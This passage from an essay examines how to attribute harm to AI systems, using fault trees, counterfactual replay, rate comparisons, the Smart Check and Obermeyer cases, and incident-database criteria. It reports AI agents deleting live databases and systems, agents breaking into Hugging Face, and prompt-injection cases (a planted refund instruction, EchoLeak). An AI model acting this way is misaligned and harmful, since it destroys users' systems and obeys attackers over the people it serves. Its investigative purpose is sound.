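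| The missing second approval | Necessary on both routes | An organisational influence if no rule required it, unsafe supervision if someone let a rule lapse | A missing control between the engineer and the live system |

The fault tree makes Amazon's argument look strong, since the permissions and the missing approval appear on both routes and Kiro on only one. But the tree also shows what the argument leaves out. If engineers hand a share *a* of their jobs to the agent, the chance of an outage on a given job is

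$$P(\text{outage}) = \left[a\,k + (1-a)\,m\right] r\,n$$

Here *k* is the chance that the agent orders a harmful deletion, *m* the chance that a person does, *r* the chance that the permissions allow it, and *n* the chance that nobody else has to approve it. Amazon's point that a manual action could have done the same damage shows only that *m* is above zero. If, to use invented figures, *k* were one in 100 and *m* one in 1,000, giving every job to the agent instead of a person would make outages ten times as common. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. That is the right kind of claim, but Amazon published no rates.

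Multiplying *r* by *n* also assumes that the two conditions are independent. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them, with the same permissions. If that policy also explains why nobody had to approve the tool's changes, the two conditions would tend to occur together and the formula would underestimate the risk.

The HFACS finding depends on how the analyst classifies Kiro. If Kiro is part of the engineer's equipment, the engineer committed the unsafe act, and the finding is much like Amazon's. If Kiro is an operator, its deletion is the unsafe act and the engineer becomes a supervisor, which is closer to the press account. Shappell and Wiegmann wrote the HFACS categories for human crews, so the categories don't determine which classification is right.

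A CAST analyst would treat "user error" as something to explain. The analyst would ask why it seemed reasonable to let Kiro proceed, who expected the permissions to be narrower, what could have shown them that they were wrong, and what information Kiro had about who was using the environment. The analyst would also examine Amazon's response to the outage, which was to make peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder wrote that this "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. I don't think it contradicts the claim, because a second reviewer is a normal protection against one person's mistakes. But the change shows that AWS could have had this control in December.

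Based on the public evidence, the broad permissions and the missing approval contributed to the outage. If the newspaper's sources are right, so did the deletion by Kiro. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether using an AI agent made such an outage more likely.

### The trouble with a single root cause

Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents arise from combinations of factors, so an investigator who names a single root cause leaves the others in place. They cite the hearings on the space shuttle Challenger explosion, where the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal failed in the cold. The seal was the physical cause, but some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the weakness. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later explained how the organisation had come to treat warning signs as normal, a problem that a better seal would not have fixed.

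A company can also choose the root cause that suits it. In its statement on the retail outages, Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. On that account, the old wiki page, the tool's advice, the engineer's trust in it and the weak containment all look like contributing causes. The tool may well have inherited its error from the wiki, but it was still part of the chain of events.

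*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an almost identical hypothetical, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No part appears to have failed on its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' behaviour and weak isolation both contributed to the break-in.

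People who use root-cause analysis can reply that few of them still believe in a single cause. They use "root" for the condition most worth fixing, because a team with limited time and money has to choose. They can add that a systems analysis may have no clear stopping point and may end up blaming "culture", which no specific person is responsible for fixing. "Root cause" also has an exact meaning in software. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) defines the root cause of an agent's failure as its first divergence from a correct execution, which gives developers a place to start looking.

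The reply is a reasonable defence of setting priorities, but it doesn't justify listing only one cause in a report. An investigator can list every contributing cause, estimate the preventable share for each available fix, and then recommend where to start. Even in software, the first divergence may not be the best place for a repair. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *ReplayRCA* that changing an action can rescue a failed run even if that action wasn't the earliest cause of the failure.

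### What AI adds to the problem

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same task and files may delete a system in one run and leave it alone in another. An investigator therefore has to ask how often the agent would have done the harmful thing, as well as whether it did.

Investigators get unusually full records, which may include every prompt, every tool call and pages of the model's written reasoning. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. The length of the logs is also a problem. Developers increasingly use other language models to read them, and *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* reports that these models tend to settle on a plausible-looking failure before they have examined all the evidence.

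Even a careful reading of a transcript can miss the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before, though it looks like the mistake. On the Who&When benchmark, the best method that *Causal Agent Replay* cites picked out the right step only about 14% of the time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues more generally that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it.

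A developer may also replace the model version behind an agent within weeks, and a test of the new version is poor evidence about the old one. Pan and colleagues say that evidence about a system's reliability stops being valid when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. In 51 incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, five current models failed to reproduce the harm, but older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 of them with the same set-up.

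### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay means running the same task again with one element changed, such as the model, the input or the permissions. In an invented example, an agent whose job is to free up storage deletes a live database. Investigators restore a copy of the system to its state just before the deletion and run the original model 50 times with its original permissions. It deletes the database in 30 runs. They then narrow only the permissions and run it another 50 times. It deletes the database in three of those runs, by starting a clean-up script that has its own permissions.

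The rate falls from 60% to 6%. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 37 and 67 percentage points, so the permissions clearly mattered. A single rerun would have been much less useful, because even with the original permissions there was a 40% chance that nothing would happen.

If the copy is faithful, the figures also apply to the original incident. In 100 occasions like it, the database would be lost 60 times with broad permissions and six times with narrow ones. If all six of those occasions are among the 60, narrow permissions would save the database on 54 of the 60, or 90%. If none of the six are, narrow permissions would save it on all 60. The chance that narrower permissions would have prevented this particular deletion, called the probability of necessity, is therefore at least 90%.

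These results don't rule out the model as a cause. With broad permissions, it deleted a live database in more than half of the runs, and a different model with the same permissions might have done so in only three runs out of 50. Both the model and the permissions would then be contributing causes, but investigators would have to test a second model to find out. The replay also doesn't show what a human engineer would have done, which is the baseline Amazon relied on. It can't establish who should have narrowed the permissions or how often agents get jobs like this one.

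Wang and colleagues used the same idea on real incidents, with a system they call ROGUE-AI. They write the effect of a hazard H on the harm h, for a model M, as

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

An experimenter can measure a hazard's effect by comparing the rate of harm with the hazard present and with it removed. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The report on the incident attributed the deletion to the use of one database for both development work and the live site. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in two versions, one in which the software tests used the live database and a matched control in which they used a temporary one. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs on the first version and in none of the 15 control runs.

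Across 108 such replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. The low rate without the hazard is less impressive than it looks, because the checks on each control include making sure that even a deliberately reckless agent can't cause the harm in it. The rate with the hazard is more informative, since it shows how readily the models cause the harm when they can. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but only 57 of the 108 produced it in the main runs. Another 39 did so after the researchers tried older or weaker models or adjusted the replication. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't check a replication against the company's logs, so it shows that the reported cause can produce the reported harm, but not that it did so in the original incident.

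Restarting an agent can also change its behaviour. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. They restore a failed run to an earlier step, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate from the rate with the replacement. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from unaided, the best of 13 diagnosing models chose replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. There were five failures that no model repaired.

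Restored copies may differ from the original run even when they agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies all agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the live run. The final scores were the same throughout, and the test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so nobody knows how much such differences would alter a real agent's behaviour. Investigators can check for them by comparing the copy with the original run before changing anything.

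### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods like HFACS to agents by sorting possible causes into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They are its training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent acts under these conditions. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind.

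Distinguishing among cognitive errors is useful because each kind calls for different evidence. In the December outage, Kiro may never have received any sign that the environment was live. It may have received a sign and ignored it, or taken it into account and judged a short interruption acceptable. The prompts and tool records would show what information Kiro had, and its written reasoning might help show how it used that information. The broad permissions fit the framework easily, since it lists excessive access to tools as a contextual factor. The missing second approval fits less well because it isn't a task, a tool or a piece of information. Pan and colleagues' scheme accommodates it better. They sort failures into technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network and governance around it, and they expect a serious incident to involve several of these at once.

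How well any such framework works depends on the records available. Ezell and colleagues tried theirs on EchoLeak, a flaw, since fixed, that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could list plausible factors of all three kinds, but without Microsoft's logs, which might have settled the question, they couldn't say whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised the difference and complied anyway.

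Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that there was no standard for what companies must monitor and no widely adopted system for recording near misses. The memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information to trace a decision, and keeping more of what users type creates a privacy problem. Official reporting templates also differ in how much they ask about causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed existing methods for rerunning agents from a saved point and found none that reported how closely the restored run matched the original.

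## Measuring how much harm the AI added across many cases

Replaying one incident can show what an AI agent tends to do in that situation. To find out whether a hospital's patients or a city's benefit claimants are worse off since an AI system was introduced, investigators have to compare rates of harm across many cases. This is difficult because organisations often start detecting more harm at about the time they start using AI.

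### The detection effect

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops payments to 200 people a year and detects 10% of these errors, or 20. It then buys an AI system that logs every decision, and auditors start reading the logs. The next year the agency wrongly stops payments to 300 people and detects 60% of these errors, or 180. The number of known cases is now nine times what it was, although the number of people harmed rose by only half.

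Known cases are the number of harms H multiplied by the share found d, so the rise has three parts:

$$\Delta(Hd) = d_0\,\Delta H + H_0\,\Delta d + \Delta H\,\Delta d = 10 + 100 + 50 = 160$$

The 10 are extra harms that the agency would have found even at its old detection rate. The 100 are harms that were already happening but that the agency used to miss. The remaining 50 depend on both changes, because they are extra harms that the agency found only by looking harder. A critic who applies the new detection rate to both periods can attribute 60 of the new cases to the AI, while a vendor who applies the old rate to both can attribute 10. The real increase is 100 people, which is more than either figure. It equals the middle term only by coincidence.

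A detection effect is a change in recorded harm that comes from finding more of it. To remove this effect, investigators can check a random sample of decisions from each year in the same way. Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and the true rate of harm is 2% in one year and 3% in the other. A sample of 1,000 decisions from each year would find about 20 harms in one and 30 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 4,000 from each year, the difference would be fairly clear. This method works only if the agency kept enough old files to check.

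### Five designs

Equal counting does not show what the rate of harm would have been without the AI. The most reliable way to estimate that is a randomised rollout. For example, an agency with 40 offices could give the AI to 20 chosen at random, then compare the rates of harm in the two groups. Because the choice is random, the groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

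The comparison is valid only if one office's AI doesn't affect another office's cases, and that condition fails if staff move between offices or copy what the AI flags. Both sets of offices must also count harm in the same way. If only the AI offices keep good logs, they will report more harm even when they cause no more, and choosing the offices by lottery doesn't fix this. Forty offices are also a small sample if offices vary a lot, even if they handle many claims. Randomising individual claims gives a larger sample, but then the same caseworker handles claims with and without the AI and may carry habits from one to the other.

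A more cautious agency can run the AI silently, so that it scores live cases while staff decide them without seeing the scores. Investigators then compare the two to see which people both would flag and which only one would. But somebody has to investigate the people only the AI flagged to find out whether those flags were right.

A silent run also assumes that staff would use the scores as intended. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. A silent run would have missed this reversal because it came from how the judges responded to the scores. The effect may be smaller in a real courtroom, where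 judges have more information than a short description.

Rerunning the AI on past cases takes even fewer resources. It usually runs each case from a whole year's caseload once, whereas counterfactual replay repeats one incident many times. The method assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that the recorded outcomes are right. Outcomes are often missing, because staff investigated only the claims that looked suspicious to them. If the AI flags someone whose claim staff approved without investigating, the file can't show whether the AI was right. The test is also too easy if developers trained the AI on the same cases.

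When the AI is already in use everywhere and only monthly figures are available, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend past the date of the change and compares it with what happened. Suppose the rate of harm rose steadily from 4% to 5% in the ten months before the AI, and stood at 8% six months after. The old trend would have reached 5.6% by then, so the estimated effect is 2.4 percentage points, rather than the 3 points between 5% and 8%. The design assumes that the trend would have continued without the AI and that nothing else changed at the same time. A new benefits law or a simpler complaints form would make the estimate unreliable, as would new record-keeping, which agencies often introduce together with new software.

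If some offices never got the AI, investigators can use them to estimate how much harm would have changed without it. Suppose the harm rate rose from 5% to 9% in the offices with the AI, and from 4% to 5% in the others over the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate of the AI's effect is 4 points minus 1, or 3 percentage points. The two groups can start at different rates, but the estimate assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the AI. That assumption could fail if managers gave the AI to the offices whose backlogs were growing fastest, since those offices might have made more mistakes anyway. Investigators can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so.

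All the designs that use real outcomes measure the AI together with the people and rules around it. An increase of 3 points may come from a bad model, or from a good model whose users stopped reading the files.

### From a rate to a person

Suppose that in a randomised rollout, harm occurs in 8% of cases with the AI and 5% without it. In 1,000 cases, that is 80 harms instead of 50. The excess share is the 30 extra harms divided by the 80, or 37.5%. This is not necessarily the chance that the AI made the difference in any particular one of the 80 cases.

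She is asking about the probability of necessity (PN), the but-for test expressed as a probability. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) shows that PN can differ greatly from the excess share.

The share of harms for which the AI was necessary equals the excess share only if the AI never prevents harm. Then the 50 people who would have been harmed without the AI are all among the 80 harmed with it, and the AI was necessary for the other 30. If the AI instead protects 20 of those 50, perhaps by reading payslips that staff overlook, only 30 of the 80 would have been harmed anyway, and the AI was necessary for the other 50, or 62.5%. If it protects all 50, it was necessary for all 80. The harm rates are 8% with the AI and 5% without it in all three cases, so even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish them.

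The excess share is therefore a lower bound. Writing p₁ for the rate of harm with the AI and p₀ for the rate without it, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that

$$\max\left\{0,\;\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right\}\;\le\; PN\;\le\;\min\left\{1,\;\frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right\}$$

and that nobody can narrow these limits without further assumptions. Here the upper limit is 1, as it is whenever the two rates add up to no more than 100%. The figure of at least 90% for the deleted database came from the same formula.

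The formula also requires the AI's cases to be comparable to the staff's. Suppose the agency gave the AI the easier half of the claims instead of assigning them by lottery. Staff harm 5% of the people whose harder claims they keep, but would have harmed only 3% of the people whose claims went to the AI. The right excess share for the AI's cases is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%, and the simple comparison understates it. Tian and Pearl give a correction, but it requires an estimate of how staff would have done on all the claims, as well as the agency's records.

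An AI system can reduce harm on average and still be necessary for most of the harm that remains. Zhang and colleagues give figures that can be read as two equally large groups of claimants. Harm rises from 10% without the system to 40% with it in one group, and falls from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall it falls from 45% to 25%, so the pooled figures give a lower bound of zero on the share of harms for which the system was necessary. But if each group has 100 people, 50 are harmed with the system, 40 of them in the first group. At least 30 of those 40 would not have been harmed without the system, so it was necessary for at least 60% of the harms.

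So it is worth breaking the rates down by group before telling anyone how likely it is that the AI harmed her. But very small groups make the estimates unreliable, and no breakdown shows what would have happened to one person without the AI. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the method to harms that come in degrees, such as days of delay. For these harms, assuming that the AI never helps anyone is no longer enough to give a single figure.

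Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity fails to identify a cause when another cause would have produced the same harm anyway. It is zero for the AI in the case where two programs flagged Ana.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried two of these approaches on its welfare applicants, first a rerun of past cases and then a live pilot. Smart Check was a machine-learning model that scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean rejection. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model with the city's help,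 officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

Amsterdam ran the model on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This partly solved the problem of missing outcomes, because staff also reviewed applications that caseworkers might have passed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged.

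| Who did the screening | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men (14% more often), people without Dutch citizenship (30% more often) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
| Adjusted model, on past applications | Men; the gaps by nationality nearly disappeared |
| Adjusted model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more often) and Dutch nationals |

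To adjust the model, the city gave less weight in training to past cases where non-Western applicants had real problems in their applications, and more weight to those where Western applicants did. In internal tests, the adjusted model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

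The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Its biases were roughly the reverse of the first model's. In November the city announced the end of the pilot, and it went back to caseworkers.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about its design. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, because it describes an employee who checked applications after the model had labelled them, not one who reviewed them independently. If Lighthouse is right, the city was comparing its model in 2023 with caseworkers who had screened different applicants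 earlier. The city could have kept a direct comparison by using a lottery to send some applications to caseworkers.

The sample may also have been too small to show much about bias. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more between the sexes about one time in 13. The gap may still be real, but extending the pilot, as the project manager wanted to do for another 12 months, would have been more useful than another round of adjustments.

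Lighthouse attributes the increase in flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have prevented the increase, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Even the direction of the bias depended on how the city measured harm. Officials chose to measure the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so on that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. When groups differ in how often their applications have real problems, a model generally can't equalise all such measures at once.

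With caseworkers as the baseline, the extra investigations look like increased harm. The bias is harder to classify. The first model's bias ran opposite to the caseworkers', even though the city had trained it on past investigations and one would expect it to inherit their habits. In the pilot, the bias ran in the same direction as theirs, but without a parallel comparison nobody can tell whether the model made it larger.

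### Health spending as a stand-in for need

An older American study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), used unusually detailed records of a working system's inputs and outputs. The study examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program calculated a statistical risk score from insurance claims and did not use race. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, covering 2013 to 2015.

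At the score where the program automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The score predicted future medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, and the program treated that lower spending as lower need.

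To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer to combine health and cost in the prediction. In the manufacturer's national data on 3.7 million patients, this cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

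These comparisons use the same program without its defect as the baseline, and the results depend on what one imagines in the defect's place. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't compare the program with the way hospitals chose patients before they had it, so the study can't show how much harm the program added. Doctors might have favoured White patients too. The unequal spending was an injustice that existed before the program, but the developer chose to rank patients by cost, and the experiments show that a different choice would have passed on much less of that injustice.

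Doctors who saw the scores could have corrected them but mostly didn't. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The share would have been 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. Developers can now look for this kind of fault before release. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting a biased target such as cost, using records from only 1,024 patients.

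### Revealing discrimination and spreading it

Building Smart Check led Amsterdam to test its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they adopt such a system. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors had argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could help people detect discrimination. A caseworker may not know why she distrusts an applicant, and may not admit it if she does. With a model, an auditor can inspect the training data and the outcome that developers chose to predict, then alter one detail of an application and see whether the score changes. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that lawyers can examine human decision-makers through testimony and tests for bias, but that this almost certainly costs more than examining a model.

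Mayson (2019) argues more broadly that, in criminal justice, anyone who predicts the future from an unequal past will carry the inequality forward, whether they use a formula or their own judgement. Returning the predictions to judges therefore wouldn't remove it, and Mayson sees algorithms as having mainly made the problem visible. Mayson also distinguishes racial disparities caused by how police enforce the law from those caused by real differences in offending. The first kind is a detection effect in the training data. For example, if police catch 60% of offenders in one district and 10% in another, a model trained on arrests will rate the first district six times as risky even if offending is the same in both.

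Critics reply that an algorithm can spread discrimination as well as reveal it. Caseworkers disagree with one another, so an applicant whom one would refuse may get a fair hearing from another. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (2025) explores how such inconsistency can soften bias. A biased algorithm, by contrast, makes the same error every time. By industry estimates, tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied scored about 200 million Americans a year. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that algorithms can also hide structural problems. They doubt that a more accurate policing model would fix much about a force whose officers don't live in the neighbourhoods they police.

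Some evidence suggests that people also find discrimination more acceptable when it comes from an algorithm. *For Me or Against Me* found that people thought unfavourable decisions they received were fairer when an AI made them than when a human did, and reacted less negatively. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025) cites research in which sexist hiring decisions provoked less anger when an AI made them. If people who are less angry also complain less, an agency that relies on complaints will record less harm after it adopts an AI, even if the true amount stays the same, because it will detect a smaller share of that harm.

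Both sides can be right, because a model makes discrimination measurable only if someone with access to the model tests for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Measurement also doesn't always need a model. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find unjustified gaps between similarly qualified people, which also works for human decisions if the records are adequate.

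Amsterdam went back to its old process even though its own analysis had found that process biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, told reporters that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory.

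## How incident databases and reporting rules decide what counts as an AI harm

Amsterdam could compare rates of harm because it had the files on its own applicants. People outside an organisation usually have to rely on public archives of AI incidents, most built from press coverage, and on reports that the law requires companies to file. Whoever keeps such a record must decide which events to include, usually without the system's logs or a comparison group.

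### Five questions for an editor

The editors of the AI Incident Database work from news articles, court filings and other public documents. In the October 2026 edition of their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell them to ask five questions before they create a record:

1. Was there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody has named the exact model?
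3. Did the AI help produce the harm?
4. Did someone suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors apply the but-for test at the third question. Here they exclude the company whose AI programme exposed employee data through an ordinary access-control failure, because AI was the programme's purpose but did not cause the exposure. If an attacker had instead manipulated a support chatbot into handing over someone's account, editors would include the case, because the chatbot would have been the means of harm.

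The fourth question excludes other cases. Editors record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. Outages count only when they have a serious effect, such as a material financial loss. Amazon's 13-hour Cost Explorer outage might therefore not count, however large a part Kiro played.

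The but-for test doesn't specify which baseline editors should use. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a case where this mattered. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but the editors were holding them back until someone documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian. The editors could have treated the surveillance itself as the harm, but Palestinians might argue that the soldiers at the checkpoints would go on harming them without the cameras, and the case could then fail the but-for test. The paper proposes a second category, the "issue", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Editors can then keep the reports in the archive without counting them as incidents.

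Atherton and McGregor also warn editors not to read too much into the word "implicated". A system can be implicated without being solely responsible, without having a proven technical defect, and without its developer having broken the law. An entry on a disputed event, such as the missile strike on the school in Minab, therefore records what sources allege about the AI's part in it but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

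### CSET's direct link

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has applied a stricter definition to part of the same database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or "harm issue" (harm that could reasonably have happened but didn't), a direct link to a system's behaviour, and a system that counts as AI.

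Two crashes illustrate the direct link. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the crash was not an AI harm because the AI had nothing to do with it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian. This was an AI harm because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

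A harm is directly linked to an AI system if it would not have occurred without the system, or had the system behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause. The second condition covers cases that the first excludes. The nurse would probably also have sent the woman home from the clinic, so removing the triage model probably changes nothing. But she might have stayed if the model had detected the gap in her record and prompted questions about her heart. Whether the delay counts as an AI harm or an inherited one can therefore depend on whether we compare the model with a better model or with the nurse.

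CSET's annotators fill in a form, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which has a field for whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. They enter "yes" if they can trace the outcome to the technology's behaviour and the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology behaved differently. They enter "no" if they can't link the two, and "maybe" if the connection is unclear. "May not have occurred" is a weaker condition than the definition's "would not have occurred", so annotators can enter "yes" without concluding that different behaviour would have prevented the harm.

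Sometimes no one can say more than "maybe" about whether AI caused a harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that what would have happened without the AI is a counterfactual question that may be impossible to answer. Developers know more than outsiders, but their logs may be incomplete, and customers may have changed the system.

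By 2024 CSET's scheme covered 214 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the annotated incidents with those that met the definition. These are some of the sectors:

| Sector | Annotated incidents | Met CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
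| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |

An incident can belong to several sectors, so adding up the table's rows wouldn't give the number of incidents that qualified. The definition excludes more than half of the incidents in education and in health, but only two of the 16 in law enforcement.

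A classification scheme can exclude an incident even when the cause of the harm is clear. For decades, American hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the formula is directly linked to harm, but exclude it because CSET's scheme doesn't count statistical or rule-based formulas as AI. The AI Incident Database does include it. If a neural network had made the same error, the same injury would count under both schemes.

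Annotators also disagree about what counts as harm. A Scottish football club installed an AI camera to follow the ball, but during one match it kept following a referee's bald head. Some would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms like this than about injuries or lost money.

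### Inferring a technical cause from a news story

An editor can be confident that an incident involved an AI system without knowing what went wrong inside the system. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures for trying to work this out from public reports.

Suppose a website's translation feature turns a harmless greeting into a threat. The annotator first labels the system's goal as translation, which any news article will mention. She then looks up the methods used by systems with the same goal in earlier incidents, and combines these with expert knowledge of translation software to infer the likely method, perhaps a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. She searches again with the method included and infers the likely failure, such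 as biased training data. For each label, she records her reasoning, links to the supporting passages, and marks the label "known" or "potential".

Pittaras and McGregor first tried this on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Annotators marked 48.68% of the labels as known and the rest as potential. These labels cover goals and methods as well as failures, and the goals are nearly always known. Each incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, so there were about 304 labels, including 148 known ones. If all 49 goal labels were known, only about 39% of the method and failure labels were known.

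The procedure can also lead annotators to repeat earlier guesses. If early annotators wrongly blame biased training data for several translation errors, the next annotator will find those records when she looks for precedents and may apply the same label. Ten matching labels are then much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations. The "potential" mark and the written reasoning help a later annotator check and correct a guess, but someone who only counts the labels sees neither.

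A bigger difficulty in separating AI harms from older failures is that the scheme lists only technical failures. It has no good place for the clerk who left out a heart condition, or for the second approval that nobody required before Kiro deleted a live system. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it fits badly when nothing technical failed, as when someone makes a convincing deepfake with a tool that works perfectly. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives because incidents usually have several kinds of cause. Until someone adds them, a tally of these labels will show technical causes for every incident counted.

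### What the counts can support

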